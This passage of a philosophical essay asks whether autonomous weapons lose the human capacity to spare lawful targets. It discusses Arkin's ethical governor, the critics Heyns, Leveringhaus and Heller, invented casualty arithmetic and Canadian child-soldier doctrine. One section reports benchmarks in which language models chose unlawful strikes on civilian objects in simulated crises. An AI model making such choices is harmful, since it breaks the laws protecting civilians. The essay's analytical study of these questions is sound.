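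A human operator can reverse the governor's decision in either direction. Firing when the governor has blocked the shot requires two authorised people to each send a separate code, and the system notifies military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin and colleagues think it may be wise to leave out the override for firing, so that the machine can err only by not firing. One operator can stop a shot alone and at once, "for whatever reasons". This is the only point in the design at which somebody could show mercy to a lawful target, and it works only if a person is watching. The system is also supposed to show the operator the orders she is neglecting.

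The last component keeps a running score called "guilt", though Arkin and colleagues stress that the robot doesn't feel anything. After an attack, the component compares the harm the robot caused with the harm it had predicted, and raises the score if the actual harm was clearly worse. As the score passes set levels, the robot loses the use of its weapons, starting with the most destructive, and at the maximum it can only watch and report. During a mission, the score never falls unless an operator overrides it.

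In the team's worked example, a drone bombs an enemy unit after predicting no harm to civilians. The bomb kills two civilians and badly damages a building nearby. The score is

0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75

out of a maximum of 100. The two deaths contribute the 2. The 50 is for civilian deaths beyond what the target's importance justified, and the 25 is for excess damage to the building. Multiplying by 0.75 lowers the score because the mission was moderately important; for a very important one the multiplier would be 0.5. The drone loses its bombs and goes on with missiles. In the next attack it kills more civilians, reaches the maximum and loses everything.

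The team calls these numbers arbitrary placeholders, so the structure of the score matters more than the values. Nearly all of the score comes from exceeding the permitted harm. Two civilian deaths that the drone had predicted and its rules allowed would add at most 1.5 points. Killing a lawful target adds nothing, so if the software had classed the girl as an enemy scout, her death would have left the score at zero.

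The researchers admit that they have not modelled compassion, and that some people may see this as a serious fault in a battlefield robot. But they argue that compassion is already "to a significant degree, legislated into" the laws of war, so a robot that strictly follows those laws shows compassion to civilians, the wounded, other noncombatants and even the environment. That is a fair description of much of the law, but their list doesn't include healthy enemy soldiers who haven't surrendered, such as those Lussu and Trevelyan spared.

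### The Taliban funeral

Arkin's team took one of its test cases from a real event. In July 2006 the American military used a drone to watch a large group of Taliban fighters standing in rows in southern Afghanistan. NBC News published a picture of them that September. CBS News' *U.S. To Probe Leaked Photo Of Taliban* reports that the military then acknowledged it had considered bombing the group, which it put at more than 100. It decided not to after determining that the men were in a cemetery, probably burying comrades killed earlier that day. NBC counted 190 fighters and quoted an officer who said "we were so excited" to find them, and who described the frustration when the rules of engagement turned out to bar attacks on cemeteries. The military's own statement gave no reason for the decision but claimed a higher moral standard than the enemy's.

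In the simulation, a drone on a hunter-killer mission finds enemy soldiers at a funeral inside a zone where it is allowed to attack. The control software proposes to fire. The governor matches the cemetery to a prohibition on attacking targets near cultural landmarks, blocks the shot and reports the reason to the commander.

The simulated drone held its fire because programmers had entered that prohibition and treated the cemetery as a landmark. Because the simulation supplied the identification, the test shows that software can apply a rule to facts somebody has already labelled, but not that a drone could tell a funeral from a parade. Arkin and colleagues acknowledge that accurate identification in battle was beyond the technology of the time in most situations.

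The test also doesn't show a machine sparing anyone its rules would let it kill. The programmers recorded the prohibition as coming from the laws of war, but according to NBC's account, it came from the rules of engagement. The treaties protect monuments and places of worship that form part of a people's cultural or spiritual heritage. An ordinary burial ground doesn't clearly qualify, and the Americans would have been aiming at the mourners rather than the graves. If the strike would have been lawful, American policy protected the fighters, not international law. The drone's operators felt little mercy if the officer's frustration was typical.

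If the Taliban had buried their dead in an open field inside the zone, with no landmark nearby, the prohibition would not have applied. The governor would have let the drone fire on the mourners, as long as it had orders to attack such gatherings. It would have done the same at the cemetery once the mourners had walked far enough from the gate. American commanders might also have allowed these strikes, since their statement ruled out a strike only "at that specific location and time". But a person could decide to spare a funeral wherever it was held.

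Arkin and colleagues tested their mission-planning software on another real event, in which a helicopter pilot was ordered to kill an insurgent he had already wounded. The software correctly warned of potential violations. But the law protects a wounded man who is out of the fight, so this case also doesn't show how the design would treat a lawful target that someone might want to spare.

### Why a machine might fire anyway

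The governor shows that a machine can obey the laws of war without shooting everyone it may lawfully shoot. Scharre may still be right about the machines that armies will actually build.

Most of the autonomous weapons now in use attack whatever matches their target profile, which amounts to the permissive rule with a crude test for lawfulness. Designers may also turn permission to fire into an obligation without noticing, as Arkin's own project seems to have done. In the description of the governor, the mission authorises the drone to attack gatherings of enemy soldiers, small convoys and tanks. In the planning software's version of the same funeral scenario, the operator learns that there is an obligation to fire on such targets. Rules of engagement mostly set out when troops may shoot, and seldom when they must, so the obvious source for a programmer whose design calls for obligations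 is the list of authorised targets. Once the programmer enters those targets as obligations, the mission rule gives the same results as the permissive one.

People outside the laboratory make a similar mistake. Article 36 (2022), a British organisation that campaigns on weapons, criticises the argument that civilian harm from a lawful attack may be regrettable but is acceptable. Its example is a 2010 American air strike in Uruzgan, Afghanistan, which killed as many as 23 civilians in vehicles thought to be carrying Taliban fighters. If people accept civilian deaths so easily because an attack was lawful, they will probably accept the deaths of enemy soldiers even more readily. Shany and Shereshevsky similarly fear that machines would use as much force as the law allows.

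Machines also don't freeze, tire or lose their nerve. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin lists soldiers' failure to shoot among the "human failings" of the battlefield, next to revenge and atrocity. He repeats Marshall's figure of 15 per cent without mentioning the doubts about it, and adds that half of the F-86 pilots in one study of the Korean War never fired their guns. He also includes "faster target engagement" among the military advantages of robots. An army that regards soldiers' failure to fire as a defect is unlikely to buy a machine that does the same.

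Machines would remove much of the accidental restraint that Glenn's veterans described, so some enemy soldiers who would have lived would die. Machines might also remove some mercy. Lussu changed his mind while he watched the Austrian, but a machine with the permissive rule would only repeat the same test, however long it watched.

### A machine with no life to lose

Soldiers often shoot early because they are afraid of dying. Arkin argues that a robot has no need to "shoot first, ask-questions later", because it need not protect itself and a commander can sacrifice it. Arkin and colleagues add that self-defence should never excuse a robot for a civilian's death, and that a robot should put civilian lives above its own survival. They concede that nobody can guarantee armies will build robots that way.

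The argument applies well to the mountaintop if there are no soldiers below the ridge. A machine alone there could let the girl walk all the way round, finish her report and go home. At worst, its side would lose some equipment and a view of the border. In the formula above, n would be zero, so the shot would have no benefit and a machine with the threshold rule would never take it.

But armed machines will often be guarding people, and Arkin's team accepts that a robot may fire to defend soldiers under attack. Waiting then puts those soldiers at risk, and they have not agreed to be as expendable as the robot. Owners may also want to protect the machine because it is valuable. Scharre describes the Sea Hunter, a $20 million American ship that can follow submarines with nobody aboard, and asks whether the navy would let an enemy climb on and take it. China once took an American underwater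 drone in the South China Sea and returned it after protests. Some weapons also can't wait. A small attack drone, for example, may have only a few minutes of battery left when it finds its target.

Patience also protects only people who aren't lawful targets. It would have saved Scharre's goatherd, whose singing cleared him. A patient machine makes fewer mistakes about who is a lawful target, which is a large benefit and perhaps the best argument for such machines. But the longer a machine with the permissive rule listened to the girl, the stronger its evidence would be that she was spotting for the enemy, and it would kill her on that evidence.

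### Tests on language models

Researchers have begun to test language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, on military decisions. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) ran 90 simulated crises in which GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 or Llama 3.1 chose a country's actions turn by turn. All three models attacked civilian objects, and they broke the legal rule against doing so at rates ranging from 16.7 to 66.7 per cent. Llama chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 0.90. A score for expected civilian casualties rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. All three models are now well behind the best, so these figures are weak evidence of what a current model would do.

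Most of this concerns unlawful targets. Drinkall also counts attacks on dual-use objects, which serve both civilians and armed forces and can be lawful targets. These attacks are closer to the girl's case, though a model might decline to attack a power station for reasons that would not lead it to spare a person.

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with problems such as human shields and military targets next to protected buildings. Small models that could run on battlefield hardware broke the law in nearly 70 per cent of cases. The best commercial models mostly complied, and models committed fewer violations when they had to set out their reasoning first.

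This benchmark's scoring is more relevant to mercy than its results are. The compliance score is the share of a model's recommendations that are lawful. A separate tactical score covers target choice, use of resources, timing and the safety of the model's own forces. A model that spared a lawful target would keep its full compliance score but get no credit for restraint, and its tactical score might fall. A developer who used such scores to choose between models would therefore tend to pick one that fires on lawful targets.

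*Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (April 2026), by contrast, describes a design that favors restraint. It sets ten rules of engagement for a language model that helps run a military checkpoint. The model may not use lethal force unless sensors have confirmed hostile intent, and it must try to calm a situation before using force. If noncombatants are suspected to be present, it may only watch and report. If someone's intent is ambiguous, the default is "defensive monitoring". An operator can't override any of these rules.

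A chirping radio would leave the girl's intent ambiguous, and her size alone should raise the suspicion that a noncombatant was present, so a machine with these rules would have kept watching her. If it had understood every word she said and classed her as hostile, it would first have had to try to defuse the situation. After that, the ten rules would neither require nor forbid shooting her.

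## Is something of value lost if a machine cannot choose to spare?

Lussu decided to hold his fire while he was looking at the man. A machine on the mountaintop could have held its fire too, but only because its designers had decided the matter beforehand. Several writers think war gets worse when nobody can make that decision in the moment, even if the machines never break the law. They disagree about what is lost, so an objection that defeats one of their arguments may not apply to the others.

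### A second threshold

In *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life* (2017), Christof Heyns accepts that machines may one day pick targets better than people do, and asks whether they should have power over life and death even then. He raised the issue at the UN in 2013, as special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, and asked governments to suspend work on such weapons.

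At present, he says, an attack in war must pass two thresholds. It must be legal, and a human being must judge it necessary and warranted in that particular case. That person can say "It's lawful, but it's awful" and hold fire. An attack by a fully autonomous weapon would have to pass only the legal threshold. He suspects the arms market may encourage manufacturers to calibrate their weapons to use all the force that the law allows. If they do, people whom a soldier would have spared will die.

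This prediction holds for a machine with the permissive rule, but not for one like Arkin's governor, which cannot attack without an instruction. The number of deaths would depend on how often soldiers spare lawful targets, which nobody has measured. Heyns gives one case, which he calls extraordinary. In December 1943 the German pilot Franz Stigler had the chance to shoot down a damaged Allied B-17 bomber. Shooting it down would have qualified him for a Knight's Cross. Instead he escorted it to safety to keep other German planes from firing on it, although as far as he knew the crew would be bombing Germany again within weeks.

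Heyns also argues that killing by machine violates human dignity, because the target has nobody to appeal to and becomes a mere object to destroy. This argument would stand even if soldiers almost never spared anybody. He admits that the targets of modern weapons seldom have a real chance of appealing to anyone. But until now nothing has completely ruled out such an appeal, and he thinks people need some hope of mercy. He also worries about the dignity of those in whose name the weapon kills, because they give up a moral choice that ought to be theirs.

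### The freedom not to fire

In *What's so bad about killer robots?* (2016), the political philosopher Alex Leveringhaus says these machines carry out decisions made by their programmers, and objects that they replace human agency in war with an artificial kind. By human agency he mainly means the ability to refuse. In *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?* (2022), Leveringhaus writes that a machine hunting enemy soldiers may make a "micro-choice" to attack one man rather than another. Once it has made that choice it will kill him, and nobody can revise the decision, whereas a soldier can still change his mind. In a passage that Shany and Shereshevsky quote, Leveringhaus writes that robots cannot "pity the poor sod" in front of them and put the gun down for that reason.

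Unlike Heyns, he doesn't think the machine violates its target's dignity. When a mortar crew fires at a trench, chance decides which of three men dies, and he sees no moral difference between that and a machine picking one of them. Enemy soldiers have no right not to be shot, and many die only because of where they happened to be. But in his view, rights are only part of morality. Killing a man may be permissible and still be worse than letting him live, and somebody has to be there to act on that difference.

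Leveringhaus accepts that this has awkward consequences. A bomber pilot at 15,000 feet never sees the people below, though he still has to decide whether to release the bombs. A supervisor may have so little time to stop an attack that the power to do so is nearly worthless. In such cases his argument gives less reason to single out autonomous weapons, and he concludes that much existing military technology is more troubling than people assume. He also grants that, because the machine violates no right, saving enough lives could justify doing without the human. Under his argument, autonomous weapons need a stronger justification, and their defenders have to provide it.

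Leveringhaus supports his view by saying that soldiers have often failed to engage the enemy even under orders. The evidence that this happens often is poor, as the doubts about Marshall's figure show. But his argument doesn't depend on it, because a freedom can be worth having even if people seldom use it or sometimes use it badly. According to Heller, Leveringhaus himself says that pity may be out of place towards a genocidal militia about to commit a massacre.

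### Choice for its own sake

Shany and Shereshevsky assume that machines can follow the law at least as well as soldiers, and find that the usual objections to the machines are then harder to defend. If the programmers allow only lawful attacks, it isn't clear why their decision to kill is morally worse than a soldier's. A critic who counts soldiers' compassion must also count their anger and cruelty. Shany and Shereshevsky therefore look for a difference that doesn't depend on soldiers being kind.

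They see the value in the bare ability to choose, an idea they draw from Walzer's naked soldiers. They accept any motive for holding fire, even "sheer whim", because what matters to them is that the soldier could either fire or hold fire until the last moment. With an autonomous weapon, someone fixes the outcome at launch or earlier, and nobody can change it afterwards.

They think this matters to both the soldier and his target. They borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that an autonomous person is part author of his own life, and argue that such authorship is part of human dignity. A soldier controls very little in battle, but the power to refuse keeps him from being a mere cog. The enemy in his sights can believe he may yet live. They see that belief as part of a dignified life, because people need to feel that their future has not already been decided.

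The laws of war never require an attack on a lawful target. Shany and Shereshevsky take this to mean that the law treats violence as a regrettable compromise and leaves armies free to use it sparingly. They argue that machines that acted on every permission would apply "the full extent of permissible force, all the time". Such a war could become almost total even if every attack were lawful.

They concede that if machines greatly reduced the harm and suffering of war, that might outweigh the loss of choice. In their view, a state that wants such weapons should have to make a strong case, ideally in its legal review, that compliance with the law would improve enough to make up for that loss. They also accept that a machine that imitated human restraint would weaken their argument.

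The most alarming part of this is the danger of near-total war, which depends on the decision rule and on how many machines a commander sends out, and has little to do with a soldier's whim. A general could use machines sparingly, or order human troops to shoot every lawful target they meet.

The value of choice for its own sake is harder to pin down. Shany and Shereshevsky do not extend their objection to software that only recommends targets, as long as a person decides whether to attack. They accept such software even assuming that the person will mostly defer to it, because he keeps the formal ability to say no. An officer who approved a thousand recommendations in a row without a pause would therefore satisfy them, even though he spared no one. Their argument seems to need another person who might relent, since a machine that rolled dice before each shot would also leave the outcome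 open. That brings it closer to Leveringhaus's pity, and to Walzer's recognition of a fellow creature, than their talk of whim suggests.

### The soldier the critics have in mind

A soldier who is free to hold fire is also free to shoot a prisoner. In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law in Copenhagen, argues that critics compare machines with an ideal soldier who does not exist, one who sees accurately, reasons calmly and keeps fear and anger out of his decisions. He cites a Norwegian study in which 59 per cent of severely sleep-deprived cadets were willing to obey an order to shoot at people they could not positively identify as combatants. In another experiment, very anxious police officers made almost twice as many wrong decisions as calmer ones and shot nearly a fifth of the suspects who were surrendering.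 Simulated combat impaired experienced US Army Rangers and Navy SEALs more than being drunk would have. Heller adds that armies have had little success in training soldiers to overcome such weaknesses.

These exercises tested tired or frightened people, not machines. Heller's view that machines will eventually obey the law better than soldiers do is a forecast, though a plausible one. The results still count against the arguments from choice, because an army that relies on soldiers to hold fire out of pity must also accept the risk that they will shoot out of panic.

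Heller is most persuasive about civilians. Compassion cannot prevent a mistake, and he cites an estimate that misidentification caused 70 per cent of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq. Deliberate killing is also common, and one monitoring project listed 20 places where attackers were intentionally killing more than 1,000 civilians a year. He thinks engineers could build machines that refuse to attack anyone they classify as a civilian, whoever gives the order. Perhaps they could, but a government that wanted to massacre civilians would be unlikely to buy them. The philosopher Duncan Purves and colleagues, whom Heller quotes, instead fear that a machine without moral judgement can't resist an immoral order as a soldier might.

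He is less persuasive about enemy fighters. He argues that nearly 90 per cent of soldiers will kill when the law entitles them to, so the mere possibility of mercy is a poor reason to reject machines. But that figure is a firing rate from Vietnam, which doesn't measure how many soldiers spared someone. If the remaining tenth did hold fire out of mercy, they would have saved a great many lives.

Heller also doubts that sparing an enemy is a good thing. He says the German whom Trevelyan let go may have gone on to execute prisoners or murder Jews. If enough soldiers held back, their side would lose, which would be welcome if it were the aggressor but not if it were defending itself. Leveringhaus thinks soldiers' pity is unlikely to stop an army from functioning, and Heller agrees as long as acts of mercy remain rare.

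On the target's hope of mercy, Heller points out that a man can't tell whether a person or a computer launched the missile that is about to kill him. The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh, whom Heller quotes, adds that a human killer may be worse to face, because the victim knows that this person could take pity and won't. Lussu's Austrian and Graves's bather didn't know that anyone was aiming at them, so they can't have been hoping for mercy. Heyns would reply that people also suffer from knowing that they may one day face a weapon that cannot spare them. Perhaps they do, but that is a lesser harm than a dying man's despair, and Heyns has no evidence of how large it is.

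### What the legal defence covers

Other defenders of these weapons argue from the law. Michael Schmitt, who answered Goodman on the duty to capture, wrote with Jeffrey Thurnher in 2013 that some autonomous systems, if properly developed and regulated, could expose civilians to less harm than other weapons do. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* argues that the principle governs how forces use a weapon, so if a machine might mistake civilian construction vehicles for tanks, some uses of it may be unlawful without the weapon itself being unlawful. A machine also does not have to infer a person's intent to respect a surrender, because the law expects the person surrendering to make it clear.

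These are good reasons to doubt that the laws of war already ban such weapons, and Shany and Shereshevsky largely agree. They find no rule in those laws that explicitly requires human control, and think human rights law gives them firmer support. In 2019 the UN Human Rights Committee declared that states should not use autonomous weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgment" until they have established that such use respects the right to life. Heyns and Shany were both members of the committee, so this support is less independent than it looks.

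A legal defence cannot answer an objection that already grants that the attack is lawful. It may even show where the law leaves the most to the attacker's mercy. An infantryman clearing a trench may be able to see that a wounded man is out of the fight, and must then spare him. A helicopter crew overhead may be unable to tell, and *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* argues that the law doesn't hold them to the same standard. Distance therefore widens what the law permits, and probably also makes pity less likely.

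Cantrell (2021), in *Arguments for Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems*, counts the loss of mercy as part of the argument from agency and concludes that it justifies regulating these weapons but not banning them. The essay also describes how navies used to rescue enemy sailors after a battle, but submarine crews stopped because it was too dangerous. Sailors in the water are out of the fight, so sparing them is different from sparing a lawful target. Still, a new weapon ended this humane custom without anyone having to decide that the custom was wrong.

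### Who gets spared

Soldiers who can choose whom to spare will probably favour some people over others. Lussu and Orwell were moved by what they shared with the men they spared, but they were Europeans looking at Europeans. A soldier may find it harder to see himself in a man whose skin, clothes or prayers are strange to him, and easier to pity a woman or a handsome boy. The law professor Jens David Ohlin, whom Heller quotes, considers it an advantage of machines that they would kill without discriminating by race, religion or nationality.

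Nobody knows how unevenly soldiers spare lawful targets. Suppose soldiers aim at 1,000 such targets, half from each of two ethnic groups, and spare 20. If 19 of the 20 belong to the group that looks like the soldiers, its members have a 3.8 per cent chance of being spared, compared with 0.2 per cent for the other group.

One defence of uneven mercy is that no enemy fighter has a right to be spared, so those who aren't spared have no complaint, just as giving money to one beggar doesn't rob the next. This defence is reasonable for a single soldier but weak for an army whose commanders know of the pattern and do nothing about it, because ethnicity then helps decide who dies, even if only among people the army may lawfully kill.

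This objection is stronger against Shany and Shereshevsky's appeal to whim than against Leveringhaus's appeal to pity. A soldier who feels pity is at least responding to something about the target, while one who acts on a whim needs no reason and can hide a bad one. People's whims follow their tastes, so sparing targets on a whim is less fair than sparing them by lottery.

Heyns argues that a machine's consistency isn't necessarily a virtue, because people who commit genocide are consistent too. The unfairness of soldiers' mercy is a reason to spread mercy more evenly, but a weak reason to abolish it. In the invented case, a machine with the permissive rule would treat the two groups equally by killing the 20 people whom soldiers would have spared, and nobody in the neglected group would be better off.

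Prejudice probably does more damage to people the law protects than to lawful targets. A soldier who can't see a stranger as a fellow creature may also be quicker to mistake a farmer for a fighter. Machines might make fewer of these errors, provided their makers haven't trained them on data with the same bias.

### An invented balance

This example compares the two effects using invented numbers and assumes that every shot kills. Soldiers have 1,000 chances to take a lawful shot and hold fire out of mercy in 2 per cent of cases, so they spare 20 people. They also have 500 encounters with people whom the law protects, and wrongly shoot 5 per cent of them, or 25. A machine with the permissive rule takes all 1,000 lawful shots but wrongly shoots only 1 per cent of the protected people, or five. It kills 20 more enemy fighters and 20 fewer protected people than the soldiers do.

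In general, the gain from using the machine is

G = P × (e − r) − L × m × (w − h)

P is the number of encounters with protected people, e is the soldiers' rate of wrongful fire and r is the machine's. L is the number of lawful shots and m is the share that soldiers withhold. The weight of an enemy fighter's life is w, where 1 means that it counts as much as a protected person's. The last term, h, is the harm that the average spared fighter goes on to do, measured in the same units. With w at 1 and h at zero, G is 20 − 20, or nothing. Changing one number at a time moves it a good deal:

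| Change | Protected people saved | Fighters no longer spared | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Soldiers withhold 0.5 per cent of lawful shots | 20 | 5 | +15 |
| Soldiers withhold 5 per cent | 20 | 50 | −30 |
| The machine wrongly shoots 3 per cent | 10 | 20 | −10 |
| Soldiers wrongly shoot 10 per cent | 45 | 20 | +25 |
| A fighter's life counts half as much | 20 | 20 | +10 |
| Each spared fighter later kills 0.25 people on average | 20 | 20 | +5 |

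G depends on the place as much as on the rates. In trenches far from any town, there might be only 50 encounters with protected people. The machine would then save two people, and G would be −18. In a crowded city with 2,000 such encounters, it would save 80, and G would be +60.

It is easy to exaggerate the harm that spared soldiers go on to do. Heller says that an enemy left alive has been trained to kill and will later do so. Some, like the Ukrainian drone pilot Serhii, do kill many people. But if an army of 100,000 kills 20,000 people in a whole war, its average soldier kills 0.2 people, and fewer after being spared, because only part of the war remains. Sparing enemies does more harm than good only if h is greater than w.

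Most of the people a spared fighter goes on to kill will also be soldiers. Anyone who counts an enemy's life at half value because he is a soldier therefore needs a reason to count their own side's soldiers at full value. A government can point to its special duties to its own troops, but it should then admit that it is favoring its own side.

If machines are far more accurate than soldiers, their accuracy would save more lives than soldiers' mercy does. Purves and colleagues, again quoted by Heller, imagine autonomous weapons cutting civilian deaths in a war from 10,000 to 1,000. Soldiers who withhold 2 per cent of their lawful shots would need 450,000 chances to shoot to spare the same number of fighters, 9,000.

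The sum looks very different if machines find more lawful targets than soldiers do, which is part of what Shany and Shereshevsky fear. Suppose the machine finds and kills 2,000 fighters, 1,020 more than the 980 soldiers would have killed. Even if each extra death counted for only a twentieth of a protected person's, together they would outweigh the 20 protected people saved. Whether to regret those deaths depends partly on whether they end the war sooner, which the formula leaves out.

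### Replies to the arithmetic

Heyns accepts that very large numbers of lives may be at stake, but he still opposes full autonomy. He points out that human rights law forbids torture even where it might save lives, and limits mass surveillance even where it would make people safer. In his view, the right to life protects a dignified life, not only "the continuation of biological existence", so the option that keeps the most people alive isn't automatically the right one. Heller thinks nobody can refute this kind of argument, because people either accept or reject the premise that it matters more to avoid dehumanising someone than to avoid killing someone by mistake.

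The comparison with torture is shaky, though. A prisoner has a right not to be tortured, while soldiers may lawfully kill the enemy fighters in the example. Under Heyns's rule, 20 protected people die so that 1,000 fighters can face humans instead of machines, and the humans spare 20 of those fighters and shoot the other 980. Only someone who puts a very high value on the manner of a lawful killing would accept that.

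Leveringhaus, like Shany and Shereshevsky, accepts that lives saved can outweigh choice, but they would say that the sum is incomplete because the only loss it counts is the 20 fighters whom soldiers would have spared. On their view, something is lost in all 1,000 cases, because each time nobody is there who could refuse. If each such loss counted as a hundredth of a life, together they would add the equivalent of 10 lives to the 20. They don't put a value on this loss, so it is hard to know how many lives the machine would have to save to justify its use. Saving only as many lives as are lost would presumably not be enough, and saving 9,000 civilians might well be, but they give little guidance about anything in between.

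An army may also have a third option, in which the machine could block the wrongful shots while a person could still decline the lawful ones. Both groups of 20 would then live. Heyns has no objection to a machine that picks targets well if people keep meaningful control of it, and he thinks armies may even have a duty to use one. But the person would need enough time and attention to say no, and Leveringhaus doubts that supervisors always have both. If an enemy has jammed the link, or the weapon must fire within a second, nobody can step in, and the machine will spare only the people its designers have already told it to spare.

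## Can this restraint be written down in advance?

An army that wanted its machines to spare people like the girl with the goats could try at least five approaches. It could forbid a machine to shoot anyone who looks like a child, require a more serious threat before it fires, make it disable people instead of killing them, have it refer certain cases to a person, or train it on human judgments about whom to shoot. Most of these would probably have kept the girl alive. They differ in what the machine must sense and when they fail.

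### A ban on shooting children

Under a ban, the machine never fires at a person who appears to be a child. It has to estimate age from height, proportions, gait and perhaps voice. That is fairly easy with a girl of five or six in daylight, and her radio would make no difference. Nallur points out that fixed prohibitions are attractive because a program is mathematically certain never to reach the forbidden state as long as it satisfies them. But that certainty covers only the program's reasoning, so a machine that mistook a child for a small adult could shoot her without breaking its rule.

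Older children are much harder to recognise. The Canadian Armed Forces' *Aide-Memoire* (2024) defines a child soldier as someone under 18, and no camera can reliably tell a boy of 17 from a man of 19. Designers can make the machine spare people when it is unsure, but it will then spare more adults too. In an invented example, 20 of 1,000 lawful targets are children, and the machine recognises 95 per cent of the children but also mistakes 10 per cent of the adults for children. It shoots one child and spares 19 children and 98 adults, so about five in six of the people it spares are adults. Commanders would want a setting that spares fewer adults, but the machine would then kill more children.

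The ban fails outright in the case of Provost's boy, who runs at troops while firing a Kalashnikov, because a machine guarding those troops would have to let him shoot them. It also would not protect the singing signaller, who was perhaps eighteen, or Lussu's Austrian officer.

### A higher threshold of threat

A stricter threshold of threat would let the machine stop the boy but spare the girl, who had no gun. Commander Rory McLay, who oversaw the drafting of Canada's guidelines on child soldiers, told The Globe and Mail that soldiers have to use whatever force is necessary if a child is pointing a gun at them and has the intent, the capability and the means to harm them or their partners. A machine applying this test would have to detect a weapon, determine where it was pointing and infer what the person holding it meant to do.

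She is safe under this test because it counts only harm that she could do herself. A soldier's account on the military website SOFREP describes a harder case from Iraq. A six-year-old whom the troops called the Flower Girl used to visit their outpost, where they gave her sweets and hugs and she gave them flowers. She also carried weapons for the insurgents, and sometimes, during a firefight, she took ammunition across the street to the people shooting at the outpost. The rules of engagement allowed the soldiers to shoot her, and a first sergeant reminded them of this, but none of them ever did.

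This is better evidence of withheld fire than Scharre's story in one respect, because the soldiers knew what the child was doing and had time to think about it. But it is still one man's account, and he doesn't say why the others held back.

A machine allowed to fire only at someone pointing a gun would have spared the Flower Girl, but one that counted the soldiers her ammunition might kill could well have shot her. The narrower threshold fails when a child hides a bomb under her clothes, because a machine that waited to see the weapon would wait too long. The Canadian definition of child soldiers includes children whom armed groups use as "human bombs". A rule sensitive enough to stop such a child might also have killed the Flower Girl. The soldiers could tell the difference because they knew her. A machine would have needed a record of her earlier visits, and somebody would have had to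 decide that hugs count as evidence that a child is not a threat.

Armies would also resist applying such a high threshold to adults, because it would protect an unarmed officer directing artillery by telephone as well as the signaller, whose carbine was on his back.

### What Canada told its soldiers

Canada has put some of this restraint into writing for human troops. In March 2017 the Canadian Armed Forces (2017) announced a doctrine note on child soldiers. Planners wrote it after talking with Roméo Dallaire, a retired general and senator, about encounters that he and other Canadian troops had had with such children. The forces call the 37-page note their first joint doctrine to give strategic direction on encountering child soldiers, and add that earlier doctrine had dealt with children on operations. Their claim is narrower than the common description repeated in the title of Legion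 Magazine's *Doctrine on child soldiers is first of its kind*.

The note tells troops to calm confrontations with child soldiers wherever possible. If they have to fire on a group, they should try to engage the adults first, because the group often breaks up or surrenders once it loses its leader. Captured children should be kept apart from adults and handed over to non-governmental organisations as soon as possible. But soldiers keep the right to defend themselves, since a child with a rifle can be as dangerous as a man with one. They must also be ready to use deadly force against children "to defend themselves or others, or to accomplish the mission".

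Those last words weaken the protection considerably. If the mission is to watch a border unseen, a girl who reports the watchers' position is defeating it. Canada's definition covers children whom armed groups use as spies and messengers, so it would include her if the Taliban sent her. But the instructions fit her case poorly, because she wasn't confronting anyone, which left little to calm, and no adult was with her for the soldiers to shoot first.

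Provost (2018), in *L'attaque directe d'enfants-soldats en droit international humanitaire*, examines the doctrine against the laws of war, which do not address attacks on children and so have left armies to improvise. In the English essay that the Royal Society of Canada republished, he would allow a direct attack on a child only if there is no viable alternative and a tangible military need. The doctrine's mission clause seems less strict. A patrol ordered to clear an area of fighters might be able to shoot the uniformed child in Provost's example, who is asleep against a tree, without breaking the doctrine, though this would break his rule.

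Provost also cites a passage in the doctrine about the hesitation that professional soldiers, particularly Western ones, may feel about shooting children. Canada's answer includes special training before deployment, and The Globe and Mail reported that the guidelines were meant to prepare troops emotionally for situations where they might have to shoot to kill. Canada therefore uses the same document to ask soldiers to spare children where they can and to prepare them to overcome some of the reluctance that already led them to do so. This preparation may be right, given what happened to the British soldiers who hesitated in Sierra Leone, but it means that putting restraint in writing can reduce it.

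A sergeant can follow the phrase "wherever possible" in these instructions because he has some idea of how long to keep shouting at a frightened boy before giving up. For a machine, somebody would have to turn the phrase into seconds, metres or probabilities, or leave the machine to work it out from examples.

### Disabling people instead of killing them

In *The Problem with Killer Robots*, Nathan Wood, a philosopher at Ghent University, argues that the usual case for autonomous weapons counts against lethal ones. Defenders say these machines will aim better than soldiers and can take risks that nobody should ask of a person. Wood replies that such machines can therefore get close enough to wound an enemy instead of killing him. An army wins by making enemy soldiers unable to fight, and a shattered knee is usually enough to do that. The laws of war forbid weapons that cause unnecessary suffering,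 and Wood takes this to rule out a weapon built to kill when one built to disable would work as well. He concludes that the machine should aim at the limbs or the lower torso.

To do this, a machine must see how a person's body is positioned, predict what a shot will do to it, and judge afterwards whether the person can still fight. It would also help to know how far away the nearest surgeon is. Wood admits that some of the wounded will die, especially where medical help is slow to arrive. He also concedes that his argument from necessity would fail if lethal machines were significantly better at winning.

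This rule fits the girl's case badly, because a rifle bullet in the leg could easily kill a small child on a mountain, and if she survived, she could still talk into the radio. Jamming the radio would have been far better. In a similar example, Provost says that an army that can disable a radar station as effectively with a computer virus as with a bomb must use the virus. A sentry machine could have blocked any report the girl had not yet made, without harming her, but only if someone had thought to fit it with a jammer.

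Lussu's Austrian officer is the stronger counterexample. Lussu let him smoke his cigarette, whereas Wood's machine would have shot him in the knee. Such a rule does some harm to everyone it is used on, including people a soldier would have left alone.

Wounding instead of killing might still save far more lives than mercy does. In the invented comparison of soldiers and machines, soldiers with 1,000 lawful shots spared 20 people and killed 980. If a machine wounded all 1,000, it would kill 100 if a tenth of them died, and 250 if a quarter did. (Wood cites a report for the ICRC which proposed that a weapon causes unnecessary suffering if more than 25 per cent of those it hits die in the field.) Hundreds of people would have terrible injuries, but most of them would presumably prefer that to being dead. Armies might not be able to fight this way, though, because a wounded man with a rifle may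 go on shooting.

### Asking a person

When killing does seem necessary, Wood would have the machine stop and ask a human overseer, and for that moment it is no longer fully autonomous. This requires a working link to the overseer, enough time, and some way for the machine to recognise which cases to send.

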